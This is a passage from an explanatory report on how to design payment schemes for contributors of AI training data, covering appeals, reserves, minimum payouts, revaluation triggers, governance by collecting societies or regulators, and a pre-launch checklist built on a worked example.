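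An appeals process has to separate three kinds of complaint. The first is that the register is wrong, for example because it credits A with files that belong to B. This needs someone who can examine evidence of ownership, like the special master in the Anthropic settlement. The second is that the valuer made a mistake, which a second calculation can settle. The third is about the utility function itself, since any function has losers once the values are known. If the contributors agreed to the function in advance, a successful complaint should change it only for the next period, so that they can't reopen the choice after seeing who gains.

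The company should hold back part of the pool until the appeal deadline has passed, because it is hard to recover money that people have already spent. A reserve of 10%, or $18,000, would cover one or two corrections of the size an audit is likely to find.

### Small payments and running costs

Sending the money costs almost nothing with three contributors, but with a million it can cost more than the payments themselves. If a transfer costs 30 cents and the company wants to spend at most 5% of each payment on transfer costs, it should send at least $6 at a time. At the median rate that stock photographers reported for Shutterstock in 2023, someone with 500 pictures earned $3.45 in half a year and would have to wait until a second payment brought the total above $6.

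A minimum payout is reasonable if unpaid balances carry over, but a company can profit from it because some people will never reach the threshold. The company should publish the total it owes in unpaid balances and move old balances to a common fund. Contributors with small balances could also receive one joint payment through a union or collecting society.

Valuing the data costs money, and the contract should state who pays. If the cost comes out of the pool, contributors pay for a calculation that many didn't ask for. If the company pays, it will prefer a cheap method. A fair compromise is to cap the cost at an agreed share of the pool and switch to a simpler rule, such as equal pay within groups, when the cost would exceed the cap.

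### When to calculate again

The contract should list the events that trigger a new valuation. A new model, a new product, a new contributor and a withdrawal are obvious ones. A change in customers is easier to miss. In the example, half of the validation examples come from cities and half from the countryside. If the proportion of rural customers is *r*, additivity gives

$$s_A = s_B = 15 - 10r, \qquad s_C = 6 + 20r$$

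Each time the rural share rises by ten percentage points, C's payment grows by $10,000 and A's and B's each fall by $5,000. The company can apply this formula without training another model. If it agrees in advance to update *r* every year from its sales records, it can't later choose a customer mix that suits it, and nobody has to renegotiate.

Frequent revaluation shifts payments because of random variation, and contributors can't plan on an income that changes every month. An annual calculation seems sensible for A, B and C, with an extra one only when someone joins or leaves or the company launches a new product. The company should also compare each new calculation with the old one on unchanged data. If the payments differ by more than the audit tolerance, something other than the data has changed.

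### Who could govern the choices

The company that owes the money is a poor choice to write these rules. Collecting societies have the most relevant experience, because they already keep registers of works and owners, negotiate rates and make millions of small payments. SACEM charges discotheques and hairdressers different rates based on how important music is to each business, a judgement similar to choosing a utility function. A 2014 European Union directive requires societies to publish annual transparency reports, handle members' complaints and let members take back their rights with at most six months' notice. These requirements cover several parts of what a data payment scheme needs. However, societies normally divide money by counting uses, so measuring how much a work contributed to a model would be new to them.

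Their voting rules would matter too. If A, B and C each had one vote, A and B would choose plain accuracy, which gives each of them $20,000 more than the 30-point threshold does. C's only protection would be the option to leave.

Data trusts, whose trustees manage members' data and have a duty to act in their interests, could choose a utility and consider matters such as privacy that a society might ignore. Jia, Oala and colleagues mention trusts as a proposal and MIDATA, a health data cooperative, as an example of collective negotiation, but they report no payments by either. For now, a trust seems better suited to giving or refusing consent for its members than to running a payment system.

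Regulators can impose duties on companies that have refused to negotiate. In the United States, a panel of Copyright Royalty Judges sets the rates for certain compulsory music licences, usually for five years at a time, after hearing evidence from both sides. Data protection authorities and state governments have mostly acted after the damage was done. Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over its use of biometric data, about twice the total value of the data deals with published prices that Jia, Oala and colleagues found. Penalties on this scale give companies a reason to keep good records, but they don't determine how much each person should receive.

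The regulator could reasonably require disclosure, independent audits and an early commitment to the utility, while a society keeps the register and sends the payments. Contributors would choose the utility through a society or a trust. A regulator that chose it for everyone would have to judge the purpose of every model and would probably fall behind as products changed.

### A checklist before launch

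Before the company pays A, B and C, each of the following should be true:

| Part | Condition in the example |
|---|---|
| Register | Dated records show whether B collected its data independently or copied A's |
| Consent | Each contributor has agreed to this product and knows when a withdrawal takes effect |
| Utility | All three accepted plain accuracy and the half-rural validation set before anyone trained a model |
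| Valuer | The valuer works for a fixed fee and doesn't know whose data set is whose |
| Disclosure | The company has published all eight utilities, the 18% and the $5,000 a point |
| Explanation | Each contributor can recalculate their own payment and find a deliberate error |
| Audit | A second valuer's payments differ by less than $4,700 |
| Appeal | The company keeps back $18,000 until the deadline passes |
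| Costs | The contract states who pays for the valuation and sets a maximum |
| Revaluation | The contract names a yearly date, the events that trigger an extra valuation, and the formula for the customer mix |
| Range | Each contributor has seen what they would earn under the rival scoring rules |

The last row refers to a statement like this one:

| | Agreed payment | Range under the three scoring rules | Cost of sharing |
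|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50,000 | $30,000 to $50,000 | $20,000 |
| B | $50,000 | $30,000 to $50,000 | $30,000 |
| C | $80,000 | $80,000 to $120,000 | $90,000 |

The payments to A and B are at the top of their range and the payment to C is at the bottom, and C is entitled to know this before signing. The range is also too narrow because it covers only changes to the scoring rule. If four fifths of the validation examples came from cities, plain accuracy would give A and B $65,000 each and C $50,000. The company should state which choices it varied to calculate the range and which it kept fixed.

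The company can fill in the last column only by asking the contributors, who may exaggerate. The agreed payment doesn't cover C's cost, so before launch the company should offer C a guaranteed minimum from its own 82%, without changing the agreed utility.
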